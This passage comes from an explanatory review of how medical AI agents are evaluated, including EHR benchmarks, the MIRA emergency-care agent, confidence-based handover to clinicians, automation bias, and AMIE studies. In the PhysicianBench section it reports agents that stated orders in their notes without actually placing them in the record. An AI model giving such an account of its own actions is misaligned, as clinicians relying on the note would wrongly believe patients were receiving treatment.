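Two internal medicine physicians wrote the benchmark's 300 tasks, which follow ten templates. The tasks concern 100 real Stanford patients whose identifying details the team had removed or altered. Half of the tasks only require finding information, while the rest also require changing the record, such as by documenting a blood pressure, ordering a test or referring the patient to a surgeon. Jiang and colleagues gave each of 12 models one attempt per task. The table shows five of the models.

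| Model | All tasks | Tasks that only read | Tasks that write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 69.7% | 85.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 72.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.0% | 52.7% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.3% | 38.7% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.3% | 50.0% | 42.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score but completed only about half of the tasks that required writing to the health record. Its success rate also fell as tasks got longer, from 100% on tasks with one step to 81.7% on those with two and 23.3% on those with three or more.

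Some failures had more to do with how models formatted their output than with medicine. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced invalid actions in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped its request in code markers. Models also failed if they answered in a full sentence when the task required a bare number. That requirement may explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5 did better at writing to the record than at reading from it.

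The program checked only that each order had a readable format, then returned a success message to the agent. It never sent the orders to the record system, because restarting that system after each task would have taken about 90 seconds. Hand-written rules later checked the orders' contents. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can write the right order, but not whether it can deal with a real system that rejects orders or displays warnings.

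According to Warner and colleagues, a follow-up study reported that GPT-4.1 succeeded on 91.0% of these tasks, and on 98.0% when the agent also had a memory. The 300 tasks come from only ten templates, so notes from one task could apply almost word for word to another, and the gain from memory may not carry over to more varied work.

### Longer tasks and newer models

Some later benchmarks test only whether agents can read records. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), for example, has 2,931 questions about patient records and no ordering tasks. By contrast, *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has agents place orders in a record system that carries them out. A program then queries the system to check whether the right orders exist.

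PhysicianBench has 100 tasks from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. The tasks cover 21 specialties and require 27 tool calls on average. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of the tasks in a single attempt, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 31.7%. The best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7%. When GPT-5.5 attempted each task three times, it succeeded all three times on only 28% of them.

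A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average. An agent with an independent 89% chance of passing each checkpoint would complete about 46% of tasks (0.89^6.7), so GPT-5.5 probably got most of the individual steps right.

Liu and colleagues examined the failures of the two best models and found few outright wrong conclusions. More often, the agent had the right general plan but left out a dose, a follow-up test or a safety warning. Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes contradicted the record, in one case describing a patient as not taking an acid-suppressing drug when the record listed one.

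When the agents failed to place an order properly, the most common reason was that they had written the correct order in their note but never created it in the record. This could be worse than an obvious failure, because a doctor who reads the note would assume the patient is getting the drug.

Newer models do better on some tests. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) ran six agents on 75 healthcare tasks, after dropping the categories that every agent could solve. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 tasks (57.3%), compared with 24 for its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 38, but a five-task difference is too small to rank them reliably below Opus 5.5.

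Making valid tool calls no longer seems to be the main obstacle. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), a simulation of online consultations, four recent models' tool calls ran successfully 92% to 98% of the time in repeated text-only trials. But the models' overall pass rates were only 6% to 20%, the highest being Gemini 4 Argon's 19.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5's 16.8%.

### MIRA

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) handles a whole emergency visit, from the first symptom to admission. *Nature* published the study, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, in June 2026. Its first author, Dyke Ferber, also led the study of the oncology agent described earlier.

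The agent works in a sandbox, a closed record system in which its orders affect nobody. It starts with only the patient's main symptom. It can then question a simulated patient, a language model that answers from the history in a real patient's notes, and call 11 tools:

| Purpose | Tools |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Earlier medical history (pancreatic cancer cases only), physical examination, laboratory tests, urine tests, microbiology, imaging |
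| Treatment | Prescribing drugs, searching for procedures, ordering procedures |
| Managing the case | Writing a plan, admitting the patient |

Together the tools offer more than 85,000 options. Over 80,000 of these are codes for operations and other procedures, which the agent finds by text search. The laboratory tool has 246 options, the urine tool 28 and the microbiology tool 176. For laboratory and urine tests, the program lets the model output only codes on the list, so the model can choose the wrong test but cannot make one up.

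GPT-4o conducts the conversation and calls the tools. The planning tool uses o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Both models are old, so the results may understate what an agent built on current models could do.

The 574 cases come from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Each patient had one of eight conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel), pancreatitis, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) or pancreatic cancer. MIRA had to name the diagnosis without being given this list.

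In appendicitis cases, for example, the agent usually took a history, wrote a plan, and requested the examination findings, blood tests and a scan. It then started drugs, ordered the operation and admitted the patient.

A simulated patient could make the task too easy by giving away the diagnosis, but a physician who reviewed 933 conversations found no case of this. The simulated patient also answered rephrased questions consistently in 99.4% of 622 comparisons. It may still give a better account of its illness than a real patient in pain would, because its answers come from a history that a doctor had already organized.

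### Diagnosis compared with physicians

MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of the 574 cases. It missed two of the 148 appendicitis cases, but correctly diagnosed only 77.6% of urinary tract infections and 72.4% of pneumonias.

The developers compared MIRA with two groups of physicians on 311 of the cases. One physician from each group handled each case, questioning the same simulated patient and using the same tools through a graphical interface.

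| | Correct diagnosis | Correct diagnosis in pancreatitis | Share of recorded blood tests requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 87.8% | 95.2% | 51.1% |
| Four board-certified physicians | 78.1% | 78.6% | 28.3% |
| Six physicians of mixed experience | 71.1% | 61.9% | 34.6% |

The lead of about 30 patients over the board-certified physicians is statistically significant. The physicians also did comparatively badly on pneumonia and urinary tract infections, so these conditions may be hard to diagnose from the information in the sandbox.

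Part of MIRA's lead may come from the extra blood tests. Hospitals normally let a doctor order a panel of related blood tests with one click, but this interface had no panels, so the physicians had to tick each test separately. A language model can list another ten tests in almost no extra time. The largest gap in accuracy was in pancreatitis, which doctors diagnose partly from a blood enzyme called lipase. A physician who overlooked lipase in the list of 246 tests would have missed important evidence, and the comparison would then reflect the interface as well as medical judgement.

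MIRA did not order more of everything. It requested 55.3% of the imaging in the original records, compared with 61.5% for the board-certified physicians.

### Treatment and admission

The treatment comparison covers only patients whom both MIRA and the physicians had diagnosed correctly. MIRA requested 53.5% of the procedures in the records, and the board-certified physicians requested 38.3%. Its drug treatment also followed current guidelines more often than theirs, by an average of 35 percentage points.

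MIRA and the physicians were both weak on antibiotics. Pneumonia was the only condition for which MIRA always chose an antibiotic that followed the guideline, and this result excludes patients whose pneumonia it missed.

When MIRA listed the drugs that patients already took at home, it found 95.2% of them, and 99.6% of the drugs it listed were correct. A board-certified physician also checked 468 of its prescriptions, for 56 patients. Only 11 had the wrong dose and 15 the wrong route (by mouth or into a vein, for example). If no prescription had both errors, 26 were faulty, which is nearly one for every two patients.

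The hospital had admitted every patient in the main set, so those cases could not show whether MIRA would send anyone home. To test this, the developers wrote 80 more cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. They based the correct decision in each case on a risk score (CURB-65 for pneumonia, sPESI for pulmonary embolism) but did not give MIRA the scores.

| Condition | Needed admission | MIRA admitted | Could go home | MIRA admitted anyway |
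|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 18 | 18 | 22 | 3 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 20 | 20 | 20 | 6 |

MIRA identified every patient who needed hospital care, but it would also have hospitalized 30% of the patients with pulmonary embolism who could have gone home. An unnecessary admission is safer for the patient than being wrongly sent home, but in a full hospital it may take a bed that someone else needs.

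### No serious interaction in 56 patients

The safety review of the same 56 patients found no serious drug interactions, no drugs that conflicted with an allergy, and no doses unsuited to the patient's kidney function. This is encouraging, but 56 patients are too few to show that such errors are rare.

Suppose MIRA causes a serious interaction in a share *p* of patients, independently of one another. The chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

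p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. For 56 patients it is 5.2%, so the result is compatible with a serious interaction in about one patient in 20. Even a true rate of 2% would leave a review of this size with nothing to report about a third of the time (0.98⁵⁶ ≈ 0.32).

| Patients reviewed, none harmed | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 56 | 5.2% |
| 311 | 1.0% |
| 574 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

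An emergency department that treats 100 patients a day would see five serious interactions a day at a rate of 5% and one every ten days at 0.1%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 patients and find no cases.

Using the 468 prescriptions as *n* would give a misleading limit of about 0.6%. An interaction involves at least two drugs in the same patient, so the prescriptions are not independent chances for one to occur. The ratings are also uncertain, since the reviewer could mark a case "likely safe" just because the record contained nothing to the contrary.

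The admission test had no missed admissions among 38 patients, but by the same formula the true miss rate could still be as high as 7.6%. That limit should probably be higher, because the developers made the 80 cases by writing four versions of each of 20 originals.

Small numbers also weaken the test of whether MIRA treats different patients alike. The developers altered the simulated patient in six ways, such as changing the patient's sex or making the patient anxious, and ran 80 cases with each change. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 10 percentage points. The developers describe MIRA's performance as stable because no fall was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. But the largest fall, after the change of sex, has a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 17.5 points, so the true effect could be sizeable.

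### The referees' objections

*Nature* also published the referees' reports and the developers' replies as a *Peer Review File*. In the early rounds the agent has the name AIDOC, which the developers dropped because a radiology company already used it. The final paper answers some of the main objections better than others:

| Objection | Developers' response | Did it meet the objection? |
|---|---|---|
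| Models from the agent's own family scored the results | A physician rechecked samples without knowing who had produced them | Mostly |
| Physicians got no credit for writing "continue home meds" | They now get full credit | Yes |
| Most of the comparison physicians were trainees | Four board-certified physicians joined the study | Mostly |
| The set left out ambiguous cases | The developers explained their exclusions | Only in part |
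| The hospital had admitted every patient | The developers wrote 80 new cases | In part |
| Tests that the real doctors had not done came back as unavailable | The developers defended the design | No |

GPT-4o might favour answers in its own style when it scores them. A physician agreed with its scores on 96.5% of 200 diagnoses and 94.5% of 256 guideline judgements, and found no sign of favouritism towards MIRA. For diagnoses, however, the check for favouritism included only 37 patients, too few to detect a small bias.

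The medication measure had penalised physicians for writing "continue home meds" and leaving the full list to a colleague on the ward, a sensible habit in a busy emergency department. The developers gave credit for this and agreed to present the comparison as a test of documentation, not of clinical skill.

One referee asked for a comparison with board-certified emergency physicians. Germany has no such specialty, so the developers recruited specialists with 7 to 11 years of practice. These specialists were more accurate than the first group of physicians but less accurate than MIRA. Ten physicians from Germany, working through a chat window on American records, remain a narrow basis for claims about physicians in general.

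The developers' reply about ambiguous cases is less convincing. They pointed out that their manual review had excluded only 26 of 600 cases, all because essential data were missing, such as an X-ray from another hospital. But an earlier, automatic step had kept only patients whose emergency diagnosis matched the one at discharge, which removed anyone the emergency doctors had first misdiagnosed. Those patients might gain the most from a second opinion, and without them the test cases are probably easier than those on an ordinary shift.

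The referees also worried that MIRA's extra testing would be expensive. The developers replied that the extra tests were cheap blood tests, not scans. They declined a request to test several thousand more cases. At a referee's suggestion, they added a warning that GPT-4o may have seen MIMIC-IV in training, in which case MIRA's scores would be too high. They consider such exposure unlikely because researchers must register to get the data.

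### What a replayed record can show

The objection about unavailable tests applies to any study that replays old records. If MIRA orders a scan that the real doctors did not order, the record has no result to return. One referee suggested that a clinician act as the record system, supplying realistic results and delays. The developers considered this a separate study. They argued that an unavailable result is safer than an invented one and resembles what happens when a machine breaks down.

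Invented results carry risks, especially for patients who have several diseases and take many drugs. But knowing which results are available can also help the agent. If it requests a CT scan and gets one, it learns that the patient's doctors thought a scan worthwhile, a hint it would not have with a new patient.

Treatment choices are harder to evaluate, because the record contains only the outcome of the treatment the doctors chose. If the agent chooses the same treatment, it does as well as the doctors but no better. Any benefit to patients would therefore have to come from cases in which the agent chooses a different treatment, and the record does not show how those patients would have fared on it.

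The sandbox contains only the first result of each test from the first 24 hours, so MIRA gets no data on whether a patient responds to treatment or gets worse. If it gives a patient with pneumonia a different antibiotic from the one the doctors used, it cannot find out whether the drug failed and correct the mistake. A good doctor treating a real patient would notice if the fever persisted and change the drug.

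When an agent chooses a treatment the patient did not receive, researchers can try to estimate the outcome from other patients who did receive it. But doctors do not always record why they chose a treatment. If they gave a strong antibiotic mainly to patients who looked very ill, the drug would appear more dangerous than it is.

Replayed records can reveal some errors without showing how the order would have affected the patient, such as a prescription that conflicts with a recorded allergy or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys that day. They can also show whether an agent completes the workflow, writes valid orders and reaches a diagnosis that later evidence supports. They are therefore a good way to reject weak agents before any patient is at risk.

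MIRA's developers expect hospitals to start with narrower jobs, such as listing the drugs patients take at home or drafting orders for a physician to approve, and they call for prospective studies. A hospital could first run the agent on current patients without showing its orders to the staff. This would avoid hand-picked cases, but it would not show how patients would have fared under the agent's orders when the doctors chose differently. Testing whether the agent's choices are better would require carrying them out for some patients.

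## When an agent should hand a case to a clinician

If an agent diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, a doctor who knows only that average cannot tell which diagnoses are wrong. The doctor must then either check every case, which saves little work, or accept a wrong diagnosis for one patient in ten. With a usable measure of confidence for each answer, a hospital could let the agent handle the cases on which it appears reliable and send the rest to a clinician, an arrangement known as selective autonomy.

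### Probability, wording and repeated runs

Developers can estimate an agent's confidence from the probabilities it computes, from its wording, or from what happens when they run the same case again. Zhang and colleagues compared all three in their study of agents that run on a hospital's own computers.

Token probability is the signal that takes the least extra computation, because a language model already computes a probability for every token it writes. Zhang and colleagues take the geometric mean of these probabilities. For a diagnosis of three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.99, the score is (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.99)^(1/3), or about 0.89. The score partly reflects wording, since a model can assign a high probability to one disease but divide it between "appendicitis" and "acute appendicitis".

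Zhang and colleagues measure how certain an answer sounds by counting hedging words from a list of 35, such as "might", "suggest" and "possible". With *h* hedges in a text of *k* words, the score is 1 − h/(k + 1), so two hedges in 49 words give 0.96. The score doesn't depend on what a hedge refers to, so "cancer is unlikely" scores no better than "cancer is possible". Other researchers ask the model to state its confidence directly. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models tend to overstate their confidence, although for chat models such as GPT-4 the stated figures matched actual accuracy better than token probabilities did.

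Repeated runs cost more. Zhang and colleagues ran each case five times and used a small separate model to convert each diagnosis into an embedding. The consistency score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of runs:

S = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ_{i<j} cos(e_i, e_j),

where *N* is the number of runs and e_i is the embedding of the diagnosis from run *i*. A negative average counts as zero. Five runs make ten pairs. If four runs end in "appendicitis" and one in "diverticulitis", six pairs have a similarity of 1 and the other four have something lower, say 0.5. The score is then (6 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.8.

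Because the embeddings come from text, the score could be too low when two names refer to the same disease, and too high when similar names refer to diseases that need different treatment.

### Open models on the hospital's own computers

Zhang and colleagues adapted their agent from MIRA and tested it mainly on MIRA's cases. They left out the 23 patients with pancreatic cancer, partly because that diagnosis depends heavily on scans and their agent reads only text. This left 551 patients with seven conditions.

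The best open model, Qwen-3.5, diagnosed 90.0% of the cases correctly, and the other three open models scored between 85.3% and 89.7%. With the same agent design, the cloud model GPT-5.2 reached 90.7%, only 0.7 points more. On cases like these, a hospital would lose little accuracy by keeping patient data in-house, but it would need powerful hardware, since this version of Qwen-3.5 has 397 billion parameters.

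The confidence tests used GLM-4.5-Air, one of the other three open models. Zhang and colleagues compared the signals by area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Consistency of the diagnosis had an AUC of 0.860, and token probability had 0.747. Hedging was more informative in the agent's written reasoning (0.792) than in the diagnosis itself, which is usually too short to contain many hedges.

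The signals also changed in different ways when information was missing. In one test, the simulated patient no longer had the medical history and made up its answers. The share of cases diagnosed correctly fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, and consistency fell sharply too. In pneumonia, however, token probability and the certainty of the wording both rose while accuracy fell, so an agent that relied on either would have looked more confident with worse evidence.

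Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compared 27 ways of measuring a model's confidence as they revealed cases in stages, from 1% of the information to all of it. None worked well everywhere. Methods that ask the model for its confidence did well on some sets of cases but poorly on another. They point out that a diagnosis can fit everything known about a patient and still rest on too little information. Their method looks up the typical symptoms of the suspected disease and checks which ones the patient has reported, denied or not mentioned. A low confidence score can then prompt the agent to ask the patient another question before handing the case over.

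### What happens to 551 cases

Zhang and colleagues simulated a rule under which the agent keeps only cases with a consistency of at least 0.90. The agent kept 49.4% of cases and was 98.9% accurate on them.

| | Cases | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent handles the case | 272 | 269 | 3 | 1.1% |
| Clinician receives the case | 279 | 230 | 49 | 17.6% |
| All | 551 | 499 | 52 | 9.4% |

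The rule sends clinicians 49 of the 52 errors, but also 230 cases that the agent had diagnosed correctly. Because the 272 cases left to the agent include only three errors, the true error rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%. The simulation covers only diagnosis, but a hospital that let the agent handle these patients alone would also rely on it to choose their treatment.

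Running the agent more times on each case makes the rule stricter. At the same threshold, three runs per case left seven errors among the cases the agent kept, five runs left three, and ten runs left one, while the share of cases kept fell from 51.7% to 46.3%. Five runs used about five times as many tokens as one. Switching to another embedding model changed the scores, and at a threshold of 0.85 the agent kept 73.9% of cases instead of 62.6%, with no gain in accuracy. A hospital therefore has to set its own threshold rather than copy the article's 0.90, and check it again after changing any part of the system.

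### When every run is wrong

Repeated runs reveal only errors that vary from run to run. If the model makes the same mistake every time, its consistency score is still high. In one published case, the patient had metallosis, a build-up of metal debris from an artificial joint. The agent consistently diagnosed POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder that affects the nerves and other organs. It had settled on a pattern that fitted much of the case and overlooked the evidence that could have distinguished the two conditions.

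Some apparent errors are faults in the answer key. In one case, the agent repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of small fatty tags on the bowel, and the radiology report supported this diagnosis. The hospital's coding system had no code for the condition, so the record listed diverticulitis.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how common shared errors are in a question-answering system built on the small model Qwen3-8B. The system generates eight answers to each question, and counting votes cannot flag an error that all eight share. All eight agreed at once on 746 medical exam questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong.

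To catch unanimous answers that are wrong, Wang and colleagues search for evidence against the answer and then ask the question eight more times. Wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, depending on the test, and correct ones 3.3% to 5.5%. A changed answer is therefore some sign of an error, but most wrong answers did not change. Using this challenge and a check on whether the eight explanations support each other, the system answered about 55% of the unanimous exam questions with an error rate of 9.0%. Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee on the error rate, but it holds only if future questions resemble those used to set the threshold, and cases from a new hospital may not.

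### How far the 98.9% carries over

The 551 cases are probably easier than those in an ordinary emergency department, because each patient had one of seven conditions and, as in the MIRA study, the emergency doctors had not initially misdiagnosed any of them. Zhang and colleagues also measured the 98.9% on the same cases they used to compare thresholds, which tends to overstate performance on new patients.

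A harder test used VivaBench, a set of 990 published case reports from ten specialties. Qwen-3.5 got 72.2% right, and the AUC for consistency fell to 0.719. With the best threshold tested, the agent would have handled 32.0% of cases alone (about 317) with an accuracy of 89.9%, which means about 32 errors, or one in ten. Case reports favour unusual diseases, so this result may overstate the error rate in everyday care, but it shows how much the safety of the rule depends on the patients.

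Accuracy was also lower for older patients than for younger adults in both sets of hospital records. The same threshold may therefore be less safe for older patients, who are already at higher risk. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the model, the complexity of the cases or how doctors had documented them.

### Who does better on the cases passed on?

Handing over a case helps only if the clinician does better on it than the agent, and the cases handed over are the hard ones. The agent diagnosed 82.4% of the 279 cases correctly. The board-certified physicians in the MIRA study diagnosed 78.1% correctly on a similar mix of easy and hard cases. But they had an awkward interface and a simulated patient, whereas a doctor on a ward can examine the patient, repeat a test or wait a few hours.

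Suppose the clinician sees the agent's diagnosis, corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones, and replaces a share *w* of the right ones with a wrong one. The total number of errors among the 551 patients is then

3 + 49(1 − c) + 230w.

If the clinician corrects half of the wrong diagnoses but changes 5% of the right ones to wrong ones, the total number of errors is 39, compared with 52 for the agent alone. If the clinician corrects only a quarter, the total is about 51, almost the same as without review. Because right diagnoses outnumber wrong ones by almost five to one, even a small tendency to overrule the agent unnecessarily adds many errors.

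Sorting cases may also change how clinicians judge them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously shift their threshold for calling a finding abnormal when software groups the suspicious mammograms together.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

The value of *c* depends on whether clinicians notice that the advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

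| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, notes that the system was fake, that it was wrong far more often than products in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have graded the same 12 mammograms without a suggestion.

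In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

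Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. This matters for selective autonomy because doctors may look less carefully at patients the agent has not flagged.

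In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. In the pilot by Roy and colleagues, however, the stronger models deferred far more often to a radiologist's remark than to a tool.

### Trials with language model advice

Language models give advice in fluent sentences, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

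The group given altered advice, which contained errors in half of the cases, scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Its first diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. The effect on a physician who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger, because only half of the cases contained an error and, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the model. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not measure whether training reduced the effect of wrong advice, but training clearly did not eliminate it.

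Explanations might help doctors spot a mistake. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases each. One group had no help. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help, while the other two formats made no significant difference.

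When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list gave the same wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for the other two formats. This is surprising, because a list of alternatives ought to encourage doubt. But GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format, about seven of the 20 with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning, so its errors with the list may have been on cases that radiologists also tend to get wrong.

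*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) examined whether physicians who repeat an AI assistant's error are following it or would have made the same error anyway. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant ran in every consultation, but physicians could see it in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it and 38.8% where they could not. Much of the agreement with the assistant's errors was therefore coincidence, because the case misled both the physician and the assistant. The remaining difference of 17 points was not statistically significant in a study of this size.

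Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the physician's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%. The comparison group could not look anything up, and one of the study's authors works for the company that makes the assistant. Still, the result illustrates that advice can mislead doctors in some cases and help them on average. The balance depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the cases that Zhang and colleagues' rule passes to a clinician, it is wrong 17.6% of the time, about 16 times the rate in the cases the rule keeps.

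One option is to show the clinician how reliable each answer is. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* reports Dratsch's suggestion to display the probability of each output. Another option is for the clinician to write down a diagnosis before seeing the agent's. That would protect the clinician's independent judgement but lose much of the time the agent saves. The trials described here did not test either option.

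### A physician reviews every case

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that interviews patients by text and proposes diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) introduces g-AMIE, a version that sends every case to a physician, however confident the system is.

One agent takes the history, lists possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow the list. Another checks every message before the patient sees it and removes any individual medical advice. After the interview, the system writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reviews and edits both alongside the full conversation, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

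Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 scenarios in which actors played patients. For comparison, early-career primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same patients under the same ban on giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had done each interview.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
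|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The human groups had no training for this unusual task, and physicians normally discuss diagnoses during a consultation, so the table probably understates how well the human groups can perform. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation, but the consultation times come from an earlier study.

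Independent physicians judged that the reviewer's edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. In the terms used above, the loss from *w* exceeded the gain from *c*. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the usual standards for judging a doctor's note may not suit notes written by AI. They also found that reviewers reliably corrected facts the system had made up. The signature makes a physician responsible for the advice, as the law generally requires, but this study gives no evidence that review makes the diagnosis more accurate.

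Reviewing was also tiring. The system's notes were much longer than the human groups' notes, and many of the edits only shortened them. In interviews, reviewers complained that they had too little freedom to contact the patient directly or to arrange more urgent care.

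## What has been tested in patient care, and how agents are authorised

Hospitals have started to use tool-using agents, but as of early December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have shown that one improves patients' health. Most existing trials either measured other outcomes, such as how quickly staff find information in a record, or tested language models that only give advice.

### Six stages of evidence

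Researchers can test a medical agent at six stages, each closer to ordinary care than the last. The table lists some of the systems described so far by stage.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Gaps in knowledge, skipped tools | Effects of missing or messy data | Ferber and colleagues' oncology agent, MAI-DxO |
| Replayed records | Wrong diagnoses and faulty orders on real data | Results of choices the doctors did not make | MIRA, Zhang and colleagues' agent |
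| Actors as patients | Poor questioning, unsafe or confusing advice | How people who are really ill behave | g-AMIE |
| Silent running | Errors on current, unselected patients | Effects of the advice on clinicians and patients | None |
| Supervised use | Practical failures, reactions of staff and patients | Whether care is better than without the agent | None |
| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Benefits and common harms | Rare harms, unless the trial is huge | None |

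Better benchmarks cannot replace the later stages. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that even the best-designed benchmark cannot settle some assumptions, such as that a proxy measure tracks real outcomes.

In silent running, suggested earlier as a first step for MIRA, staff do not see the system's output. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests this as an intermediate step for language models that grade clinical text, and it would suit agents too. According to *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, doctors in San Diego silently ran a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for nine months. They looked for cases in which it went wrong and adjusted it before it went live. An agent that orders tests is harder to run silently, because nobody carries out the tests that only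 the agent orders.

### AMIE with actors and then with patients

Google's AMIE has advanced further through these stages than most systems. In June 2026, *Nature* published a study of a version that manages a patient's treatment over several visits. The study compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios from five specialties, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

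*Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, by the cardiologist Eric Topol, describes how this version of AMIE works. One agent talks to the patient while a slower one plans the care. The planning agent reads clinical guidelines, drafts four plans and merges them into one, which takes about 80 seconds. Actors played the patients over three visits, about two days apart, and 30 physicians rated the results. By the third visit, AMIE's plans scored 98% and the physicians' plans 81%. AMIE scored 95% for precision of treatment, compared with 67% for the physicians, and 100% for following guidelines, compared with 86%.

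The guideline scores probably overstate AMIE's ability, since the scenarios reflected British guidance and AMIE had guidelines in its input. Topol also doubts that following guidelines more closely is always better, because they suit most patients but don't account for an individual's fears, past experience and costs. AMIE's greater precision is more clearly useful. In one example, the physician wrote only that the patient should get an antibiotic, while AMIE named the drug, the dose and the number of days, and added a check for penicillin allergy. On the harder questions in a separate test about drugs, AMIE scored 58%, compared with 48% for physicians who could look things up.

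*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested another version of AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. It asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. This version placed no orders, and neither patients nor doctors saw its management plans. A physician watched every chat live, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk or in distress.

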